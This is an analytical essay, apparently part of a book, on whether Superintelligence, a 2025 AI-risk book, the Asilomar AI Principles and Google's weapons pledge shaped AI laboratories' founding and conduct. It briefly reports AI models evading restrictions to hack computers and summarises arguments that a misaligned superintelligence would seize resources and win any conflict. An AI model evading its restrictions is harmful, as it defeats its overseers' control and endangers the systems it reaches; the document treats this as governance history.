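It is hard to credit *Superintelligence* with Musk's alarm about AI, because he was already worried before it was published. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis warned Musk about the danger of AI in 2012, and Musk then invested in DeepMind partly to keep watch on it. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind, he tried to arrange a rival offer because he did not want Google's co-founder Larry Page to control the future of AI. In June 2014, weeks before the book appeared, he told CNBC that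 he saw a potentially dangerous outcome from AI. By then he had already spent money and effort on the problem that OpenAI later claimed to address.

Altman is a better candidate. In February 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He described Bostrom's book as "the best thing I've seen on this topic", and his reasoning resembles Bostrom's. He thought a machine might kill everyone without malice, because people were in the way of some other goal, and that progress could look slow and then get out of control very quickly.

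Altman had read the book and his doctrine was similar to the book's, which meets the first of Skinner's conditions for influence. Three months after the post, he wrote to Musk about founding a laboratory. Both men knew of the book before they decided to found one, so the claim of influence passes that hoop test.

### What the founders wrote to one another

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines the court exhibits with emails that OpenAI published.

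On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured as a non-profit but with start-up-like pay. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On June 24 Altman set out a fuller plan in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and a board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

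The two motives in these messages are fear of the technology and fear of Google, and Altman's argument depends on both. If he had thought AI harmless, it would not have mattered much who built it first, and the urgency would have been harder to explain if DeepMind had still been a small independent company.

From November, much more of the correspondence is about recruitment and rivalry. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Three days before the launch he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On launch day Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The following February Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one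 mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk's remark about talent makes OpenAI's founding announcement weaker evidence of what its founders believed. The announcement promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, which is close to Bostrom's principle of the common good. Musk and Altman may have believed this, but they had a reason to write it even if they didn't, because they wanted to appeal to researchers who could earn far more elsewhere.

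Private plans are better evidence that the concern was real. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He had nothing to gain by inventing this for Musk alone, although he may have known Musk would like it.

None of the emails in the archive from May 2015 to September 2016 mentions Bostrom or his book. This is only weak evidence against the book's influence, because two people who have both recommended a book don't need to cite it to each other. Lawyers also selected the exhibits for a dispute about OpenAI's non-profit status and who controlled it, so they could easily have left out an email about philosophy. Some passages are also redacted.

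One exchange does show the founders answering an argument from Bostrom's field. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, criticised their plan to distribute AI as widely as possible. Someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent it to Musk on January 2, 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised the worry that in a "hard takeoff", when a machine's abilities rise very suddenly, open publication could help an unscrupulous person build an unsafe system first. He answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

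Yudkowsky and the people around him had used the phrase "hard takeoff" for years, whereas Bostrom preferred "fast takeoff". Sutskever's wording therefore came from the blog post and that wider circle, not from the book.

### What the founders said later

Musk gave a different account of OpenAI's origin in court. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he testified, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The term here means someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* adds that Musk asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit.

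Accounts conflict on when the insult happened. Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013. Musk dated it in court to 2015, and The New York Times placed it at his birthday party that July. If it happened in 2013, Musk was at odds with Page before he could have read Bostrom's book. If it happened in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan, so the insult cannot have started the project. In other interviews Musk has described many late-night arguments with Page about safety, and a disagreement lasting years is a more believable cause than a single insult.

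Musk also had a reason to tell the story this way, since he was trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued AI would be safe only out of the hands of people trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. In 2017, when the founders discussed a for-profit arm for OpenAI, he wanted to be its chief executive with majority control. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had lost a power struggle and resented it.

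Even so, his account of the rivalry matches documents from the time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence filed before the trial shows that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case concerned what OpenAI did with its mission, so the outcome does not settle where the mission came from.

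Altman has credited at least two other people with helping to bring about OpenAI. In a private message to Musk in February 2023, which Fortune (2026) quotes from court papers, he said he did not think OpenAI would have happened without Musk. Altman was trying to calm an angry benefactor, so he was probably flattering him somewhat, but Musk's early funding and ability to recruit make the claim plausible. The same month, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

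That last remark may have been partly a taunt. Yudkowsky was by then calling for a halt, and he had said that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. But the part about DeepMind has independent support.

### DeepMind and the other sources of the idea

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, four years before Bostrom's book. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on "machine super intelligence", and a Canadian affiliate of Yudkowsky's institute had given him a prize for it. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer of DeepMind. In 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board.

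DeepMind's founders had therefore talked about extinction and bargained for safeguards before *Superintelligence* was published, so for that laboratory the book can only have recorded a concern that some of them already had.

The claim fails Skinner's second condition, because the founders of OpenAI could have found the doctrine in several other places. Musk heard it from Hassabis. Yudkowsky had been publishing the main arguments online for more than a decade, and Bostrom drew on them. Altman was getting the argument from people as well as from a book. In the second part of his 2015 post, he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts.

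Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute, invested in DeepMind, mentored Altman and was among OpenAI's first donors. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a dinner in November 2023 at which Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had won over half of OpenAI's staff to his beliefs. Thiel was surely exaggerating, but he knew both men well and did not mean it as a compliment.

Companies were also investing in AI for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. Google bought their company the next year, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory at the end of 2013. By early 2016, according to Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. Companies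 willing to pay this much would have kept expanding AI research even without Bostrom's book.

A reader commenting on the email archive goes further and suggests that any complaint would have served Musk as well as the one about Page. In this reader's view, people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so they would have found some fault with whoever was ahead. This is hard to test because it fits almost any evidence, but it does explain why neither man seems to have looked very hard for a way to improve the laboratory that already existed.

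Musk's support was probably necessary for OpenAI, but he feared AI and Google before *Superintelligence* was published, which limits what the book can have contributed through him. Altman proposed the project, and the book may have led him to do so earlier or with more conviction, but he was learning the same things from Yudkowsky's associates. The book probably had some influence on when OpenAI began and how its founders described their purpose, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary for OpenAI to exist.

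### Influence against the author's advice

If the book did move Altman, it moved him to do something its author had not recommended. That still counts as influence, as Genentech's switch to artificial genes did. A warning can lead a reader to build the dangerous thing by these steps:

1. The reader accepts that the technology is possible, and that whoever gets it first may decide everyone's future.
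2. The reader concludes that nobody can prevent it.
3. The reader trusts the people now in the lead less than himself.
4. The reader therefore tries to build it first.

Bostrom supplied the first step, though others had done so before him. The other three appear in Altman's May 2015 email, in almost the same order. The second step does not follow from the first, and someone who doubted the second could have put the same effort into regulation.

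Altman had also called for regulation in the second part of his blog post, and he and Musk had been discussing a public letter about it. In his June email he advised releasing the letter only after the laboratory was under way, since he expected more people to support it then. He offered to leave Musk's name off. Altman thus put regulation, which was closer to Bostrom's advice, at least as Goertzel understood it, after starting a laboratory that would add a competitor.

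Bostrom's reasoning about races implies that another competitor makes matters worse, because each developer has less time to spare for safety. OpenAI and DeepMind were soon competing for researchers. OpenAI had offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it raised everyone's salary by $100,000 to hold off DeepMind, and two months later Musk told Brockman to go higher for new recruits. Another commenter on the archive blames OpenAI's founders for intensifying a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. That overlooks Google's own researchers and Facebook, but those companies did not then describe general AI as their goal, as DeepMind and OpenAI did.

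Yudkowsky's influence is clearer than Bostrom's because an introduction to an investor has a date and witnesses, which makes it easier to trace than a book's effect on a reader. He introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor, Google bought DeepMind, and the purchase alarmed the people who founded OpenAI. Some evidence supports each step in this chain, which led to two of the companies he now wants to stop. Someone else might have funded DeepMind, so the size of the effect is unknown even in this case.

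### A second book, for a different audience

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on September 16, 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies now make AI. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its performance improves, rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot determine its aims by inspecting the result. Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that a superintelligence made this way would want what people want. They argue that it would take the resources people need and win any conflict, much as a chess program is certain to beat a human player even though no one can predict the moves.

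*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much more specific request than *Superintelligence*. It calls for every country to halt large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A laboratory cannot claim to have met this request by hiring a safety team.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had about 5,000 advance orders before publication and reached The New York Times bestseller list dated October 5, 2025. The list reflects a week's sales and shows little about who bought the book or, as Chartier warned, how they read it.

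Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Guardian made it a book of the day, while a critic in The New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual. Some of the harsher criticism came from people who take the risk seriously. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier found the book more accessible than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's earlier writing but less coherent, with premises that they never fully explain. She also complained that they fail to update their views.

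The endorsements are weaker evidence of the book's influence than they seem, because people who already agreed with it were the most likely to lend their names. *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists praise from the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Daniel Kokotajlo, among others, and remarks that many of the endorsers had been in the fight over AI risk for years. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, but he resigned in 2024, the year before the book came out.

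### Politicians and laboratory staff after the 2025 book

The strongest claim that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a political effect comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs its authors. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress, whom it did not name, had told its staff that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. Politicians often compliment authors they meet, and an institute raising money has good reason to repeat the compliments. But MIRI also conceded, against its interest as a fundraiser, that "it remains to be seen how much this translates into action". In a newsletter, MIRI (2025) added that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had testified to Canada's House of Commons, and that its staff were spending more time with policymakers in Washington.

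On September 23, 2026, a year after the book's publication, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill resembling the book's proposal. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and has little chance in a Republican Congress. The sponsors also wanted the United States to seek international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

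The sponsors' announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not name the book. It gives recent events as reasons, such as AI models evading restrictions to hack into computers and automating research on building smarter AI. Sanders also had other texts to draw on. At a panel he held in April 2026, he cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). An open letter of October 2025 had also called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The book may have helped to make a ban seem worth proposing, but Skinner rejected this kind of claim about atmosphere.

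Some laboratory employees now express views much like the authors'. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the Sanders bill and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Coxon cited three years of work at the two companies as background and called the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a warning shot, but did not mention the book.

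Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, endorsed the post and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, so he knew the argument long before the book appeared. Any influence Yudkowsky had on him came through years of research and conversation.

No documented change in any laboratory's conduct traces back to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No company has cited the book as its reason for cancelling a model or delaying a release. The laboratories keep most of their deliberations private, but the book's main request was to stop frontier AI development, and a large effect of that kind would have been visible from outside.

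Coxon's post suggests why another persuasive book would have had so little effect. Coxon thinks many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but keep building because they expect everyone else to be less responsible. Altman gave Musk much the same reason in 2015, when Altman had no laboratory to give up. By the 2026 trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

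## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drew up 23 principles for AI at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk signed the principles, and research leaders at Google, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them. Unlike readers of a book, the signatories had at least agreed to something, but no funding agency backed the principles as NIH had backed the biologists' rules.

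### The 2015 letter and Musk's grants

The Future of Life Institute had published an earlier text, which did come with money. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), released a letter from leading researchers on January 11. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want, and attached a list of topics. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Ilya Sutskever (then at Google), Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They did not ask anyone to stop or delay anything, so a laboratory could agree with the letter without changing its work.

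Musk's $10 million gift followed four days later. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. But Musk was already worried about AI, and had attended the conference and signed the letter himself. The letter can't have convinced him that the danger was real, though it may have convinced him that respectable scientists would accept money to work on it.

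Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that contributed $1,186,000, called the institute's request for proposals the first formal one in the field. Nearly 300 teams applied. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that 37 projects shared the money over three years. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy. Others went to Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and to a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute. Dario Amodei helped review the first round of applications.

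Open Philanthropy thought some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere without the grants, but doubted that most would have. It also noted that some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between rounds, perhaps because the budgets were small. That may have been one reason deep learning, the method behind most later progress, was under-represented.

The grants therefore changed what some academics worked on, but any effect on laboratories was indirect. The best candidate for such an effect is the work of Paul Christiano, who led one of the projects and then joined OpenAI. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's preferences, a method that companies later used for chatbots. But Christiano was already working on such problems before the grant and might well have done the same research without it.

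### How the institute chose 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting of the principles. The organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and looked for overlaps to turn into principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups criticised the draft and wrote new principles, sometimes in several versions. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept only those with at least 90% support.

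The Asilomar procedure was likely to record existing opinion. It drew on points that published reports shared, which people already believed, and its 90% approval rule let slightly more than a tenth of attendees block a principle. Because the attendees included industry leaders, a principle that would have heavily burdened their companies was unlikely to pass.

A demanding text can still win wide agreement. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 approved a strict statement almost unanimously, but they voted on it as a whole, so anyone who disliked one rule had to accept it or reject them all. At the 2017 conference, attendees could remove a demanding principle and keep the rest.

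The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now has 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers and the rest from other supporters, such as Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. They signed as individuals, so no company committed itself to the principles. Many of the best-known signatories, including Hassabis, Musk, Russell and Hawking, had also signed the 2015 letter, which suggests that the principles mostly attracted people who already held these views.

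Signing didn't require full agreement. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but told the institute he was bothered by the principle against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities. He thought it implied an immediate danger of superhuman AI, and he was much more worried about job losses.

### Whether Asilomar led or joined a wave

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short page about the conference, describes the principles as "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Many similar lists followed, but several came earlier. The Partnership on AI, a group that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up, published its tenets in September 2016. In December 2016, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, released the first draft of its guidance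 on ethical design.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for AI ethics guidelines and found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. The Asilomar list is the thirteenth oldest of the 76 documents for which they give a date. Companies produced the most documents (19), followed by government agencies (18). *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a later review that covered 200 documents.

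The dates in this count allow a rough test of whether the Asilomar principles prompted other organisations to write their own. If they did, the rate of publication should have increased after their release on January 30, 2017. Eight other documents appeared between late September 2016 and that date, or about two a month. Another 21 appeared in the remaining eleven months of 2017, so the rate stayed about the same, before rising to three a month in 2018. The numbers are small, and the search may have favoured documents that the institute knew about, since two of the four web directories that Jobin and colleagues started from were the institute's own. That bias would, if anything, make Asilomar look more central than it was.

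Shared wording gives more direct evidence that the principles both drew on earlier texts and influenced later ones. Principle 14, that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", uses the same words as the first tenet of the Partnership on AI, published four months earlier. Principle 4 calls for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers, where the Partnership had "cooperation, trust, and openness". Principle 23, on developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, closely follows the common good principle in Bostrom's 2014 book and keeps its name. In December 2017 UNI Global, an international federation of trade unions, published ten principles for AI. One of them combines the sentence about benefiting as many people as possible with a lightly edited version of principle 15, on sharing prosperity. The federation almost certainly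 took both from Asilomar.

The institute borrowed from earlier texts, and others borrowed from it in turn. The principles that the lists had in common spread furthest. Jobin and colleagues sorted the 84 documents' contents into eleven themes, of which the most common were transparency (in 73 documents), fairness (68) and avoiding harm (60). Superintelligence and self-improving machines, which set Asilomar apart, are not among the eleven, though some documents may have treated them as kinds of harm.

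The simplest explanation for the whole wave of AI principles is a common cause. AI research and the market for it were growing fast, and the press and the scientific literature were full of fears about jobs, bias and misuse. Even organisations that had never heard of Asilomar had reason to publish a list of principles.

### Testing the principles against conduct

Most of the principles cannot be tested because they describe a good state of affairs without specifying who must bring it about. One is that AI should benefit as many people as possible, which a company can claim of almost any popular product. Under principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, but the principle sets no amount, so a single grant would satisfy it. Several others depend on words such as "commensurate" or "feasible", which signatories can interpret for themselves. Principle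 19, which bothered Weld, is about people's assumptions rather than their actions.

Principle 10 has a different problem, which is that its standard is unclear. Under it, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that people can be assured the systems' goals align with human values. If that requires a guarantee, every signatory who builds such systems is in breach, because nobody knows how to give one, but if it only requires an honest attempt, probably no signatory is in breach.

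Principles 5, 18 and 22 come closer to naming conduct that an outsider could check.

Under the fifth principle, race avoidance, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Some cooperation already existed. Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together in June 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind continued this kind of collaboration with their work on human preferences, which came out a year later, five months after Asilomar.

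In 2019 OpenAI went further and released its language model GPT-2 in stages, weakest version first, so that people could look for misuse before the strongest was public. This could work only if nobody else released an equivalent, and an undergraduate soon reproduced the model. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and covers this and similar attempts to control the sharing of AI research. Shevlane found minor successes but slow progress overall, and resistance from other researchers.

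After the success of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, Google hurried to release competing products. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing them. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had signed the principles. This looks like the race that principle 5 was meant to prevent, but Google could reply that it cut no corners, since the laboratories had never agreed on safety standards. Cooperation began before the principle was written and weakened when a rival threatened Google's business, and there is no sign that anyone was following the principle at either point.

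**Autonomous weapons (18).** The principle reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Arms races are mainly between governments, so the signatories could not keep this promise by themselves. One signatory, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, told the institute that such a race was already under way among the world's militaries.

A laboratory could still refuse to take part in an arms race in autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Musk had signed an open letter against such weapons in July 2015, so for them principle 18 recorded an existing position. In July 2018 both men, and DeepMind as a company, signed a much more definite pledge not to take part in or support the development of these weapons. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. The contracts don't show that anyone broke principle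 18, because military work doesn't necessarily involve building weapons that pick their own targets. Google's separate 2018 pledge is easier to test because it named things that Google itself would not do.

**Self-improving systems (22).** The principle calls for strict safety and control measures on AI "designed to recursively self-improve" in a way that could make it better very quickly. For years no laboratory had such a system. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to write more efficient programs. One of those programs shortened Gemini's own training by about 1%, which is a kind of self-improvement, though not a rapid one.

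Laboratories have since given AI a much larger part in their research, but principle 22 still doesn't clearly apply. A general coding model is not "designed to" improve itself, even if its makers use it for that every day. The principle also doesn't define which measures count as strict. From 2023, companies began to publish specific rules about AI that can do AI research. They didn't need the Asilomar list for the idea, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made it familiar long before.

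### What legislators did with the principles

In April 2018 California Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced ACR 215, a resolution that reproduced all 23 principles and expressed the legislature's support for them as guiding values. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and shows that the Senate passed the resolution on August 30. A concurrent resolution of this kind states the opinion of both houses and creates no duties for companies or anyone else.

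The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) described the resolution as legislation and as a historic show of support, but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley said the resolution would help reinforce California's competitive edge in AI. That is an odd benefit to expect from endorsing principles that warn against racing, and it suggests he didn't think they would hold companies back.

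Five years later another assemblyman, Josh Hoover, tried to renew the endorsement with ACR 96. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) found the new resolution virtually identical to the old one. No organisation, including the institute, had registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to 0 on August 14, 2023. The Senate sent it to its judiciary committee nine days later and took no further action.

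AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the resolution as enacted in November 2024. This appears to be a mistake, since CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) marks the resolution as failed and Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) shows no action after the committee referral. Even if enacted, the resolution would have had no legal force.

California legislators evidently found it easy to endorse AI principles, regardless of their source. On the day ACR 96 went to the committee, the state filed another resolution, which both houses had passed. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) gives its text, which endorses the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". ChatGPT had generated that resolution, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

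The institute also testified to Vermont legislators who were writing a law, though the testimony itself had no legal force. Representative Lucy Rogers, who had asked for the institute's comments, helped take an AI bill through the state's House, as VPIRG's *AI Bill moves to VT Senate* records. In 2022 Vermont passed Act 132, which binds the state government. *Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview* (Combs and Raiche, 2025) explains that the act set up a division and a council to oversee AI systems.

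The testimony may have helped, but the act more likely came from Vermont's own AI task force, which the state created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in 2020. In any case, the act deals with how a state uses AI, not how laboratories develop it.

The Asilomar name still has some appeal. A conference at the same site in April 2026 produced another set of principles, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies presents in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026).

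### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the Asilomar principles, but researchers can test the effect of a code of ethics by giving it to some people and not others. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

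Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 situations, mostly adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had described online, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests.

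The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded two students who had apparently not spent time on the code.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, a shift of roughly a quarter of the answers or more. Some questions also left little room for the code of ethics to change answers. When asked whether to copy their employer's software code to a personal drive to work at home, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code of ethics already gave the cautious answer. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested the text of the code and not the value of an ethical culture. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which a code was associated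 with fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no effect.

It is hard to generalise from this experiment to AI companies. Participants read a code written by someone else once, then reported what they would do in an imaginary job, with no deadline, manager or money at stake. Laboratory leaders who help draft principles and sign them publicly might feel more bound by them, and they can change what a whole company does. But they also face much stronger pressure to ignore what they signed, so the effect on laboratories could be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

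The study also found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind, but it is consistent with incidents restraining engineers more than codes do.

### The dispute over principles without enforcement

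Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared the guidelines then available and asked how far developers put them into practice. He complained that ethics has no means of enforcement, so a company that breaks its principles usually suffers bad publicity at worst. He cited the ACM experiment as evidence that codes have almost no effect on developers, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion.

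In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine to explain why principles are not enough. Doctors also work from broad principles, but they share the aim of helping the patient and have a long professional tradition, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and bodies that can end a career. AI developers have little of this, and they owe duties to an employer whose interests may differ from the public's. The 1975 Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA support his argument, since they depended on NIH's power to withhold grants.

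In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), Luke Munn argued that AI ethics principles are too vague to guide anyone, that they are ignored in the industry and in the training of its workers, and that breaking them has no consequences. He also worried that they distract from more effective measures. Jobin and colleagues report a related suspicion that companies publish principles partly to avoid regulation.

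One reply is that principles work slowly, through a profession's culture. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) accepts that broad principles rarely translate into rules for engineers, but argues that they can shape what people in the field regard as normal. This may be true, but it is very hard to check, and Skinner's objection to claims about atmosphere applies to it. With 84 lists in circulation by 2019, nobody could say which one had shaped the culture.

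Wording from voluntary principles can later enter law, and part of that route is documented for the Asilomar principles. In 2018 AI4People, a European project under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, condensed six existing lists, including Asilomar's, into five principles. The European Commission's expert group drew on that work for its ethics guidelines of April 2019, and the preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 cites those guidelines. The preamble also mentions the risk of models that copy themselves or train other models, a concern similar to the one in principle 22.

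Regulators can impose heavy fines under the act, which counters Munn's claim that principles are useless in general. The act is much weaker evidence that the Asilomar principles in particular had an effect. The other five lists, including the Partnership on AI's tenets, overlapped heavily with them, and by 2024 many people had warned about self-replicating models. European legislators would probably have written much the same law even if the institute had never held its conference.

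## Google's pledge on weapons, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, about a year and a half after the Asilomar AI Principles, Google published its own AI principles, which ruled out building weapons. It deleted the ban in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose.

### Project Maven and the staff letter

In September 2017 Google took on a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. That month Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, emailed colleagues to warn them to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the deal. The New York Times later obtained the email.

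News of the contract spread in March 2018, and in April employees sent a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, the signatories asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed. Roughly a dozen employees resigned in May, and more than a thousand AI researchers signed a letter supporting the protest.

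On June 1 executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The Intercept (2018), citing people who knew of the decision, reported that they did not promise to turn down other military AI work. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). Google published its AI principles on June 7.

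Google therefore published the principles six days after the decision they might seem to explain. They could have caused it only if managers were already following a draft. In a post about its cloud business the same day, Google wrote that it had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, which hints that managers had a draft to follow. But Google still signed the contract. Greene's reported remark is better evidence of what caused the decision, because she named the backlash as a problem, which was awkward for an executive to admit. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also attributes the decision to internal protest.

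The staff letter was a text that did influence Google in 2018, probably because of who had signed it. Google needed these people to build its AI, and some had shown that they would leave.

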